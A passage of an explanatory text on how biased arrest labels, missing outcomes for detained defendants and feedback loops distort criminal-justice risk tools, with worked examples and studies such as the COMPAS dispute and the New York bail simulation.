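To make the test more realistic, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted future arrests from a person's age and number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real arrest records but simulated who later committed a crime, since the county had no record of it. They gave each person a probability of offending based on age and past arrests, then raised or lowered it for people arrested in a heavily policed district. A parameter, ρ, set the direction and size of this adjustment. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of offending if ρ is 0. If that person was arrested in a heavily policed district,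 the chance falls to 21 percent when ρ is −1 and rises to 67 percent when ρ is +1.

For simulated offending, the simple model had the higher AUC when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody knows the true value of ρ, so these results do not show that dropping the neighbourhood would improve predictions in that county. Someone who believes that people in heavily policed districts offend more than others with the same age and arrest record could accept the simulation and still keep the neighbourhood in the model.

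### A test in health care

A better test needs data on both the proxy and something closer to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found such data in health care. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs, and these scores often predict future spending as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that this puts Black patients at a disadvantage, because unequal access to care means less is spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

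Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending. The complex one used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details. The simple one left those out and used 128 inputs about the patient's current health. The researchers then checked how many of the patients with the highest scores had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

At every programme size, the simple model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so including it shifted places to people whose care was expensive rather than people who were sick.

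This is much stronger evidence than the felony simulation, because nobody had to invent the outcome. But the data are artificial. Obermeyer and colleagues released them in place of the original records to protect patients' privacy, and they only approximate the statistical patterns in those records. The number of chronic diseases is also an imperfect measure of need, since doctors may fail to diagnose people who rarely see them. The result shows that extra inputs can do harm in practice, but it doesn't show that neighbourhood has this effect in any particular risk tool.

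### Errors in the inputs are easier to correct

Past arrests are also inputs to most risk tools, and the same policing affects them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) distinguishes label bias from *feature bias*, which is error in the inputs. Suppose a Black defendant and a White defendant have sold drugs equally often, but police have arrested the Black defendant more often. A model that gives every past arrest the same weight will overestimate the Black defendant's risk. If the label is accurate, the model can correct this when race is included as an input, because past drug arrests will be less predictive for Black defendants in the data.

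Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a starker case, a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of White residents are. A model without data on residents' group membership has to treat every arrest as equally informative, but with that data it can learn to give less weight to the arrests of minority residents.

Suppose that 40 percent of people with a genuine past arrest commit a new offence, compared with 10 percent of people with a false one. Among people with a past arrest, the true risk is then 40 percent for White residents and 25 percent for minority residents. Also suppose that these two groups are the same size and that every new offence leads to an arrest.

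| Model | Score for White residents | Score for minority residents |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate label, group unknown | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Accurate label, group known | 40% | 25% |
| Half of minority residents' new arrests false, group unknown | 45% | 45% |
| Half of minority residents' new arrests false, group known | 40% | 50% |

If the label is accurate, a model that uses group membership as an input scores both groups correctly. But if the false arrests continue, they also contaminate the label. Another 25 percent of the minority residents then have a new arrest without a new offence, which doubles their recorded rate to 50 percent. The model that uses group membership now rates minority residents as riskier than the other group, and its score for them is less accurate than the score from a model without that input. Ludwig and Mullainathan's argument therefore holds for an outcome such as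 a missed court date, if courts record it equally well for everyone, but not for rearrest in a city where the false arrests continue.

Knowing a person's group is not enough to correct a biased label, because different combinations of behaviour and policing can produce the same records. A rearrest rate of 20 percent could come from a group in which 40 percent offend and police catch half of them, or from one in which 80 percent offend and police catch a quarter. An analyst needs information from outside the records to tell these apart. In the two-area example, someone who knew that police catch half of offenders in H and a tenth in L could divide 22 percent by 0.5 to get the true figure of 44 percent for H, and 4.9 percent by 0.1 to get 49 percent for L. For real offences, estimates of the share of offenders caught are scarce and uncertain.

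Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how well family history predicts colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease, even though they developed it slightly more often, which suggests that their family histories were less complete. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent among White participants but had no detectable effect among Black participants.

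When Zink and colleagues added race to the model, the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613, but the predicted risks matched the observed cancer rates more closely for both groups. The share of Black participants in the riskier half rose from 66 to 74 percent. The label was a cancer diagnosis, drawn partly from state registries and death records, and it probably captures cancer far more completely than an arrest record captures crime. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help a model trained on a biased label.

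The law is also an obstacle in criminal justice. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that current discrimination law, written with human decision-makers in mind, prohibits some designs that use group membership, even to undo a bias.

### When predictions steer the police

So far the errors have come from policing that the model does not influence. In *predictive policing*, a model forecasts where crime will occur, the police send patrols there, and the crimes they find become training data for the next forecast.

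Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but last year's records show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. Police find crime in proportion to the number of patrols. If the department divides its patrols 60 to 40, next year's records will show the same split, and the original error will persist. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the records will show no crime in the other district.

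Most of the evidence for such loops comes from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential one from 2016, in which Lum and Isaac applied a policing model to drug crime in Oakland and found that it would repeatedly send officers to poor and minority neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with *hot spots policing*, an older method that sends officers to places with high recorded crime.

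Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some simulations the drift was towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the city and on which crime records the model uses.

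A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols would end up after long use of the algorithm, so it does not rule out a slow feedback loop.

This loop affects risk tools mainly through their training data, because a court's risk score does not direct patrols. If a city's patrols keep returning to one district, its residents will have more recorded arrests, and a tool trained on the city's records will reproduce that pattern. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of loop an especially pernicious form of label bias.

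Courts can also create feedback loops. A high score may lead to closer supervision, which reveals more violations. If those count as failures, the score has helped produce the outcome it predicted. A high score can also contribute to a jail sentence, for which the PSA can add two points to the person's new-arrest total the next time police arrest them, whether or not their behaviour has changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that officers and prosecutors might also act differently because they expect a tool to influence the judge, but concede that such effects are hard to measure.

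These loops probably work more slowly than the ones in predictive policing, because a patrol model can take in new crime records every day, while a points system keeps the same weights until its developers revise it. Lending is a closer parallel. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions affect later data, gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans and then collects data only on the applicants it approved. Similarly, when a court detains the defendants with the highest scores, their outcomes are missing from the developers' next dataset.

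## Whose outcomes are missing from the data?

Data on pretrial outcomes cover only the defendants whom judges released, because nobody finds out whether a detained person would have come to court. Statisticians call such outcome data *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge notices that 60 of them have family in court and releases them. Six of those released (10 percent) miss a hearing. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 16 (40 percent) would have missed a hearing if released. The true rate for the whole group is 22 percent, but the data show 10 percent and don't include which defendants had family in court.

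A tool trained on these data estimates that everyone with this record has a 10 percent risk of missing a hearing. If the county relies on that estimate and releases all of them, it will have more than twice as many missed hearings as it expects. The data also make it look as if the judge carelessly jailed 40 people whose risk was only 10 percent.

Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help, because the rate among ten thousand of them would still be 10 percent. An analyst also could not detect the problem from the records, because they would look the same if having family in court made no difference and the 40 detained defendants would also have missed court 10 percent of the time. The records are consistent with a true figure anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the 40 would have missed court, to 46 percent, if all of them would have.

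### Information that only the judge has

The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same records, which statisticians call *ignorability*. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) give a defendant's demeanour as an example of what can violate this assumption. Someone who seems responsible may be more likely to be released and also more likely to return to court.

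*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives examples from Harris County, Texas, where judges write down reasons for some bail decisions. Some reasons referred to crimes in other counties that the local database did not cover. Others described details of the alleged offence, such as a woman hitting her head after the defendant dragged and dropped her. In other cases, the form contained errors.

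A common statistical correction counts released people more heavily the less often judges release people with the same record. If judges release one in four people with a given record, each person released counts as four. In the example, each of the 60 released defendants would count as 1.67 people, so together they would represent all 100. The estimate would still be 10 percent, because the correction can't account for a difference that nobody recorded.

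Reweighting also fails if judges never release people with a certain record, because there is nobody to give the extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) note in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that defendants in New Hampshire arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. A model has to estimate their risk from data on people accused of other things.

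De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest trusting the experts where they nearly always agree. For example, if people with a certain record have less than a 5 percent chance of release, developers would treat the judges' prediction as the outcome. The researchers tested this on data from a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The method did not change overall performance on the real data, because there were few reports that the workers almost always rejected. It helped a great deal in a partly simulated version, in which the workers' confident rejections were correct by design. In bail cases, judges may agree only because the law forbids release, so their agreement may be weak evidence about whether the defendant would come to court.

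Jung and colleagues make a more hopeful argument for using incomplete data. They show that under certain conditions a tool can rank people well even if its estimates of their risk are wrong. They used 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large city to create artificial datasets in which they knew every outcome. After hiding some of the outcomes, they could still build nearly optimal release rules.

But the ranking can be wrong. Suppose judges release everyone with a second type of record, and 15 percent of them miss court. The tool ranks this group as riskier than the original 100 defendants, whose rate in the data is 10 percent, although the original group's true rate is 22 percent.

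Money also affects whose outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may only set the bail amount, so release depends on whether the defendant pays it. If two equally risky defendants each need $1,000 and only one has it, the data will include only that defendant's behaviour after release.

### Contraction

One way to compare an algorithm with judges is to use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced this method under the name *contraction*. It works like this:

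1. Find a lenient judge and a stricter one who receive similar cases. Say each sees 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the stricter one releases 70.
2. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. All their outcomes are known.
3. Let the algorithm choose the 20 riskiest of them to detain, using only what was on record at the time of the decision. That leaves 70, the same number as the stricter judge released.
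4. Count how many of each 70 missed court.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 70 | 9 |

In this invented case, the algorithm's choice of whom else to detain is better than the stricter judge's, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained person would have done.

Contraction can also show that a judge has information the algorithm lacks. Suppose a more lenient judge sees 100 defendants like those in the first example and releases 90, of whom 17 miss court. To match the original judge's 60 releases, the algorithm has to detain another 30, but it can only choose them at random because all the records are identical. About 11 of the remaining 60 will miss court, compared with 6 of the 60 whom the original judge released.

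The method assumes that the judges' cases are comparable, which is plausible if courts assign them more or less at random. It also assumes that the outcome depends on the release decision and not on who made it. If the lenient judge explains court dates more clearly, the comparison is unfair to the stricter judge. Finally, judges must vary enough in leniency, and the most lenient must hear enough cases, to give a reliable count.

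Contraction cannot evaluate a policy that releases people whom even the lenient judge detained. In the third row of the table, the 10 people the judge jailed stay in jail, so the result reflects the decisions of both the judge and the algorithm. The row therefore can't show what would happen if a county let the algorithm decide every case, or if it released 95 percent of defendants.

### The New York bail simulation

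Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York City, published in final form in 2018, is the best-known attempt to compare judges with an algorithm. It used arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Removing duplicates and cases that needed no release decision, such as those that ended at the first hearing, left 758,027 of about 1.46 million cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court. They chose this outcome because it was the only legal basis for the pretrial decision in the city's non-felony cases. They also treated the decision as a choice between release and detention, leaving out whether to set bail and how much.

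They then simulated a rule that detains the defendants with the highest predicted risk. The rule reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. For a court that jails 1,000 defendants and has 1,000 failures among those it releases, the largest reductions would mean about 753 failures with 1,000 people in jail, or 581 people in jail with 1,000 failures. The court could also get part of each reduction, but not both in full.

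As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, the study measured crime mainly by missed court dates, so a fall of 24.7 percent does not mean that a quarter fewer people would be robbed or assaulted. But when the researchers checked other outcomes, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the rule could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. The results also held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges cared about a defendant's job or marriage. These checks make omitted payoffs less of a concern, but the crime figures still depend on arrests and so leave out offences that never reached the record.

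Selective labels affect the simulation too, because a new rule would release some people whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes can only be estimated. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also used contraction, which works well in New York because judges there differ so much in leniency. Contraction showed that the algorithm could outperform some of the judges. This supports the claim that judges often detain the wrong people, but it doesn't independently confirm the 24.7 and 41.9 percent figures, which also involve releasing people whom lenient judges had jailed.

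The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court. Because those outcomes are known, missing data cannot easily explain this finding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges give too much weight to striking information and often rely on signals that predict little.

The results are also a best case because they assume that courts follow every recommendation, but judges in Virginia followed fewer than half of the recommendations they received.

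### Later tests of the New York result

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, looked for decisions that neither a judge's own goals nor private information could justify. Ludwig also co-wrote the original study. The new analysis covers the 25 judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total, and uses a test that Rambachan (2024) developed in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*.

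The test first uses lenient judges' decisions to set a limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been. In the earlier example, a lenient judge released 90 of 100 people with the same record, and 17 missed court. Even if the other 10 had all missed court, the total would be 27. The original judge released 60 people, 6 of whom missed court, so at most 21 of the 40 people that judge detained would have missed court, or about 53 percent. The possible share of the whole group who would miss court narrows from between 6 and 46 percent to between 17 and 27 percent.

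The next step is to check each judge's decisions for contradictions. Suppose a judge releases some young defendants who miss court 60 percent of the time, but detains others who would miss it at most 53 percent of the time. A judge who cares only about age and the risk of missing court has no reason to do this, however strict or lenient the judge is towards the young. The estimate that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes is based on such contradictions. These judges tended to treat defendants with low and high predicted risk too similarly.

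The conclusion depends on what judges are assumed to care about. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several assumptions, under which judges' priorities could vary with a defendant's race, age or whether the charge was a felony. But if judges also want to spare people with families, and family circumstances are related to missing court, the test could wrongly count mercy as a prediction error. The test has to limit judges' possible reasons for treating people differently, because otherwise any decision could be justified.

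Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the roughly random assignment of New York judges to estimate the average risk of all Black and all White defendants, including those detained. They extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In the example, one judge released 60 people and had 6 missed hearings, while the other released 90 and had 17. A straight line through those points reaches about 21 missed hearings at 100 releases, close to the true 22. But there is no data beyond 90 releases, where the line might bend.

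Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the working paper behind the study of 62 bail judges, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But an evaluation of the PSA that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise found that the tool's recommendations led to more errors than the judges' own decisions and would have imposed cash bail too often. Kleinberg and colleagues built their model for one city, while the PSA serves many places, so success for one is weak evidence about the other.

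A randomised trial can partly address the lack of data on whether detained defendants would have missed court. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly divided into two equal groups, and judges see risk scores only for the second group. They release 800 defendants in the first group, of whom 120 miss court, and 750 in the second, of whom 90 do. Because the division was random, about the same number in each group would have missed court if everyone had been released, although that number is unknown. The score therefore led judges to detain 50 more people overall, a net increase of about 30 who would have missed court and 20 who would not.

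D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this result, which comes from a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The framework also shows that a trial cannot determine exactly how well an algorithm would perform on its own. The uncertainty comes from people whom the judges detained but the algorithm would release, and it grows with their number. Combining both arms of the trial gives a narrower range of estimates for the algorithm's performance than comparing it only with the most lenient decision-makers, as the 2017 method does.

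Newer methods extend these ideas from evaluating tools to building them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calculates ranges for measures such as the false positive rate when judges have information that isn't in the data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train a model as well as test one. Statistics can't recover everything, however. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers when judges have information that the data lack. Exact answers require assuming that the recorded facts account for who is missing and that everyone had some chance of release.

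### Old data and new places

Even complete outcome data can describe people unlike those a tool will assess. New York changed its bail law significantly in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig warn that findings from 2008–2013 may not apply to the new system. When a law restricts the use of bail, judges release people they would once have jailed, and old data contain few outcomes for people like them. These releases produce the missing outcomes, but developers have to wait for the cases to finish and then update the tool.

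Moving a tool to another county creates a similar problem. Suppose developers build a tool in a county where 20 percent of released defendants are rearrested, and a second county, with a rate of 10 percent, adopts it. If rearrested defendants have similar records in both counties, and so do those who are not rearrested, a score that means a 30 percent risk in the first county would mean only a 16 percent risk in the second. The tool would rank people equally well in both counties, so its AUC would not reveal the error.

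If a tool overestimates local risk and local outcomes are available, analysts can correct it by reducing everyone's odds by the same factor. That won't work if the same input predicts risk differently in different places. Not having a car, for example, may matter much more in a rural county than in a city with good bus service. Data from different counties may also be missing different people, since a county with strict judges has outcomes only for the defendants who looked safest to release.

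Supervision changes the outcomes as well. Suppose a county releases 100 people and supervises 50 of them. Of those supervised, 12 percent miss court, but 24 percent would have done so without supervision. Of the other 50, 18 percent miss court. The overall rate in the data is 15 percent, but it would be 21 percent if nobody were supervised. Another county that adopts the tool but cannot afford the supervision will have more missed hearings than the scores suggest, even if its defendants are the same.

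### Small groups

A large dataset can still contain very few people of a particular kind. Rambachan and Ludwig had 569,265 cases in their main sample, but if they had reduced every recorded characteristic to a yes-or-no answer, they would have had 134,062 different combinations, with an average of about four cases each. They also excluded everyone who was neither Black nor White from the sample, so their results provide no direct evidence about Asian defendants, for example.

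Women are a minority in most criminal-justice data. Suppose a dataset covers 9,000 men, of whom 5 percent are rearrested for a violent offense, and 1,000 women, of whom 2 percent are. A model that cannot distinguish men from women predicts 4.7 percent for both, more than twice the women's actual rate. This seems to happen in practice. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score.

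Developers can build a separate model for women, as they did for PATTERN. But in this example its data would include only 20 violent rearrests, and even the average rearrest rate of 2 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. A pooled model is more stable but may consistently overestimate or underestimate women's risk. Adding more men to the data makes the pooled model look more precise but doesn't make its predictions for women more accurate.

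### The sampling error in the COMPAS data

People can also be missing because researchers didn't follow them for long enough. This happened in the best-known public dataset on risk tools, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled for *Machine Bias*. It covers defendants in Broward County who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014, and records their later arrests through March 2016.

To study rearrest within two years, ProPublica needed people whom it could follow for two years, which meant those with scores from before April 2014. It correctly dropped people with later scores if they had no new arrest. But it kept those who did have one, as Barenstein (2019) discovered in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Everyone in the dataset with a score from after 1 April 2014 was therefore a recidivist. There were 998 of them, and removing them changes some results a lot and others hardly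 at all:

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Rearrested, among those with medium or high scores | 61% | 52% |
| Not rearrested, among those with low scores | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Low scores, among those rearrested | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The last row barely changes because the 998 extra recidivists had about the same scores as the other recidivists. But estimates of the chance of rearrest based on the original data would be too high at every COMPAS score.

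By 2019 this was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, and most researchers had used it as it was. Northpointe also missed the mistake when it used the data to defend COMPAS. Barenstein doesn't suggest that the company made a similar error in building the tool. The racial gap that made *Machine Bias* famous remains after the correction, with a false positive rate of 44.8 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for White defendants.

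## Can fairness be tested against a biased outcome?

*Machine Bias* reported a racial gap in false positive rates, which started a long argument about what makes a risk tool fair. This led to a proof that two reasonable tests of fairness usually conflict. But both tests compare scores with rearrests, so they can give the wrong answer if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another.

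### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin and colleagues began with two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. An 18-year-old Black woman with a record of juvenile misdemeanors had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She scored 8 out of 10 for risk. A 41-year-old White man with convictions for armed robbery had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools, and he scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

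The wider data showed a pattern similar to that in the pair of cases, which proves little on its own. The false positive rate was 44.8 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for White defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share of rearrested people who had received low scores, was about 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for White defendants. After the journalists adjusted for criminal history, later recidivism, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

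In its *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor equivant rejected the conclusion that COMPAS scores were racially biased. Its main defence was *predictive parity*, meaning that people the tool flags are equally likely to have a new arrest whatever their race. ProPublica's own figures came close to meeting this standard. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged White defendants had a new arrest within two years. Other researchers defended COMPAS by arguing that its scores were well calibrated by race.

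The two sides asked about different groups of people. The journalists looked at everyone who had no new arrest and asked how many the tool had flagged, while the company looked at everyone the tool had flagged and asked how many had a new arrest.

### Why a tool can't usually pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two tests conflict when base rates differ. In the paper's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants were rearrested. Both rates are too high because of the sampling error that Barenstein found, but the proof requires only that they differ.

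In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 51 percent, 510 have a new arrest. If the tool misses 40 percent of them, it flags the other 306. If 60 percent of all flagged people have a new arrest, the tool must also flag 204 people who do not. Since 490 people have no new arrest, the false positive rate is 204 out of 490, or 41.6 percent.

With a base rate of 39 percent and the same two assumptions, the tool flags 234 of the 390 people with a new arrest, along with 156 others. The false positive rate is then 156 out of 610, or 25.6 percent. In general:

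false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool flags nobody or never flags anyone wrongly.

A designer can choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as White defendants, while keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) equal, would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, up from 28 percent. Alternatively, the designer could set a different cut-off for each group and let the PPVs differ.

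The choice matters because of what courts do with a score. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would have no new arrest, Black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than White defendants (12 × (0.448 − 0.235)). If a high score instead led to extra help, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

The journalists and the company both treated rearrest as a true measure of reoffending. Chouldechova ends by acknowledging that the real concern is reoffending itself, and that fairness tests may mislead if police catch offenders from some groups more often than others.

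### An equal tool that looks unequal

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 400 people in each group reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 300 of the reoffenders and 100 of the other 600 people. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in A and three quarters of those in B, at the same rate for flagged and unflagged reoffenders, and they arrest nobody who did not reoffend.

| | True figure in both groups | Measured in A | Measured in B |
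|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 225 of 400 (56.25%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 250 of 800 (31.25%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |

The tool treats the two groups identically, but an analyst with only arrest records would think it was unfair to group A. In those records, group A has the higher false positive rate, and flagged people in group A are less likely to be rearrested.

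The analyst might then recalibrate the tool so that its scores match the arrest rates in each group. Flagged people would score 37.5 percent in A and 56.25 percent in B, although 75 percent of them reoffend in each group. A court that detains everyone who scores above 50 percent would detain all 400 flagged people in B, the more heavily policed group, and nobody in A.

Uneven policing can also hide a real inequality. Suppose a different tool has predictive parity, with 45 percent of flagged people rearrested in each group. If police again catch half of reoffenders in A and three quarters in B, then 90 percent of flagged people in A actually reoffend, compared with 60 percent in B. The people flagged in B pose much less risk than those flagged in A, yet the tool passes the test the vendor used to defend COMPAS.

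In the first example, heavier policing lowers a group's measured false positive rate. Black defendants in Broward County had the higher rate, so this mechanism can't explain the gap the journalists found. If police there were more likely to catch Black reoffenders, the true gap could be wider.

### How much label bias would change the result?

No one knows how many reoffenders the police missed in Broward County. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) therefore uses *sensitivity analysis*, calculating how much bias it would take to overturn a finding.

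Their parameter, α, is the share of White defendants who reoffend without being arrested, minus the same share among Black defendants. To keep the main analysis simple, they assume that police catch every Black reoffender and arrest nobody by mistake. An α of 0.04 then means that 4 in every 100 White defendants reoffend without being arrested. If another 39 are rearrested, police have missed 4 of 43 White reoffenders, or about 9 percent.

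COMPAS passes a standard test of calibration by race when the outcome is rearrest. At an α of 0.04, it could fail the same test for reoffending, depending on the scores of the reoffenders who were not caught. It would fail whatever their scores were at an α of about 0.07, which corresponds to police missing about 15 percent of White reoffenders and no Black ones.

A second test compares the groups at each score from 1 to 10. Twenty hidden reoffenders would be enough to make COMPAS fail this test if they all had a score of 8, as would 30 spread across scores 6 to 8. For comparison, Chouldechova's version of the data has 2,454 White defendants.

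Label bias can also make a well-calibrated tool appear to fail. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. An α of 0.03 could account for the whole discrepancy. In the score-by-score test, this would require 1,001 hidden White reoffenders, or 6.9 percent of all White reoffenders. If the state responded by lowering White offenders' scores, it may be correcting a bias that does not exist, and it would widen the racial gap in punishment.

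They also tested a common reading of the impossibility proof, that the unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of different reoffending rates. If Black and White defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often, α would be 0.12. With the rounded figures above, their formulas would still give unequal error rates in that case. The actual false positive rate for White defendants would be roughly 5 to 29 percent, well below the 45 percent for Black defendants. The actual false negative rate for White defendants would be roughly 36 to 60 percent, above the 28 percent for Black defendants.

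Counting the hidden White reoffenders, however many there are, can't narrow both gaps at once. It would raise the false positive rate for White defendants only if the tool flagged fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders, and it would lower their false negative rate only if the tool flagged more than 52 percent of the hidden reoffenders.

These results show only what could be true. They allow for extreme cases, such as every hidden reoffender having one of the highest scores, so the ranges are wide. At an α of 0.12, the AUC for White defendants could be from 0.51 to 0.84, compared with a measured 0.69. The main analysis also assumes that police miss more White reoffenders. For assault and robbery, the police data from 16 states suggest the opposite, in which case the correction would have to be reversed.

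### Estimating the offences that police missed

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the missing offences. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012 to score 10,000 people on four tools with public formulas. The tools were the PSA's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests, Virginia's pretrial tool, and a reconviction scale from England and Wales.

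They first matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The scores differed little, as one would expect from tools that rely mainly on arrest history. The researchers then estimated how many offences lay behind the arrests:

1. They used national surveys to estimate the chance that an offence leads to an arrest, by sex, age and race. For drug offences and drunk driving, the survey asks people about their own behaviour. For violence and property crime, it asks victims.
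2. They divided the number of arrests in each group by that chance. For example, 30 arrests at a 10 percent chance imply 300 offences, of which 270 are unobserved.
3. They assigned unobserved offences at random to people in the same group, with a higher chance for those who already had arrests for that type of offence.
4. They matched people again, this time on the combined record of observed and simulated offences.

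The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded those of matched White people, as a percentage of each tool's range:

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| England and Wales reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

On the PSA's scale of 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point. The gap grows because a White person has probably offended more often than a Black person with the same number of arrests, if police are more likely to arrest a Black person for each offence.

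The researchers compared scores between matched people but did not check them against later offences, so this does not directly test calibration. If people with the same history of offending are equally likely to offend again, the gaps in scores imply that the tools overestimate Black people's risk relative to White people's. But the data can't rule out that people with the same history differ in how likely they are to reoffend.

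The simulation also needs assumptions that researchers cannot check against any dataset, such as how strongly past arrests predict undetected offences. Zilka and colleagues varied these assumptions, and the gap between Black and White people persisted. The results for Hispanic people were much less stable, partly because the victim survey had too little data on them.

National arrest rates may also be wrong for Harris County. When the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gap in the PSA's new-arrest score doubled to 14.2 percent. They did not test smaller racial differences in arrest rates, so the experiment does not show how much milder the bias could be. They also suggest that the new-arrest score is sensitive to drug and drunk-driving arrests, where racial disparities are large. A judge concerned mainly with violence would have more reason to look at the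 violence score, where the gap is smaller.

### Label, threshold or prediction itself?

In a 2019 *Yale Law Journal* article, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem lies deeper than the label, because all prediction projects the past into the future. If a society's history has made some event more common among Black people, any accurate forecast will predict it more often for them, whether an algorithm or a judge makes the forecast. Removing race from the inputs or abandoning algorithms would not change this. She suggests that the state rethink its response to high risk, for example by offering support where it now uses detention.

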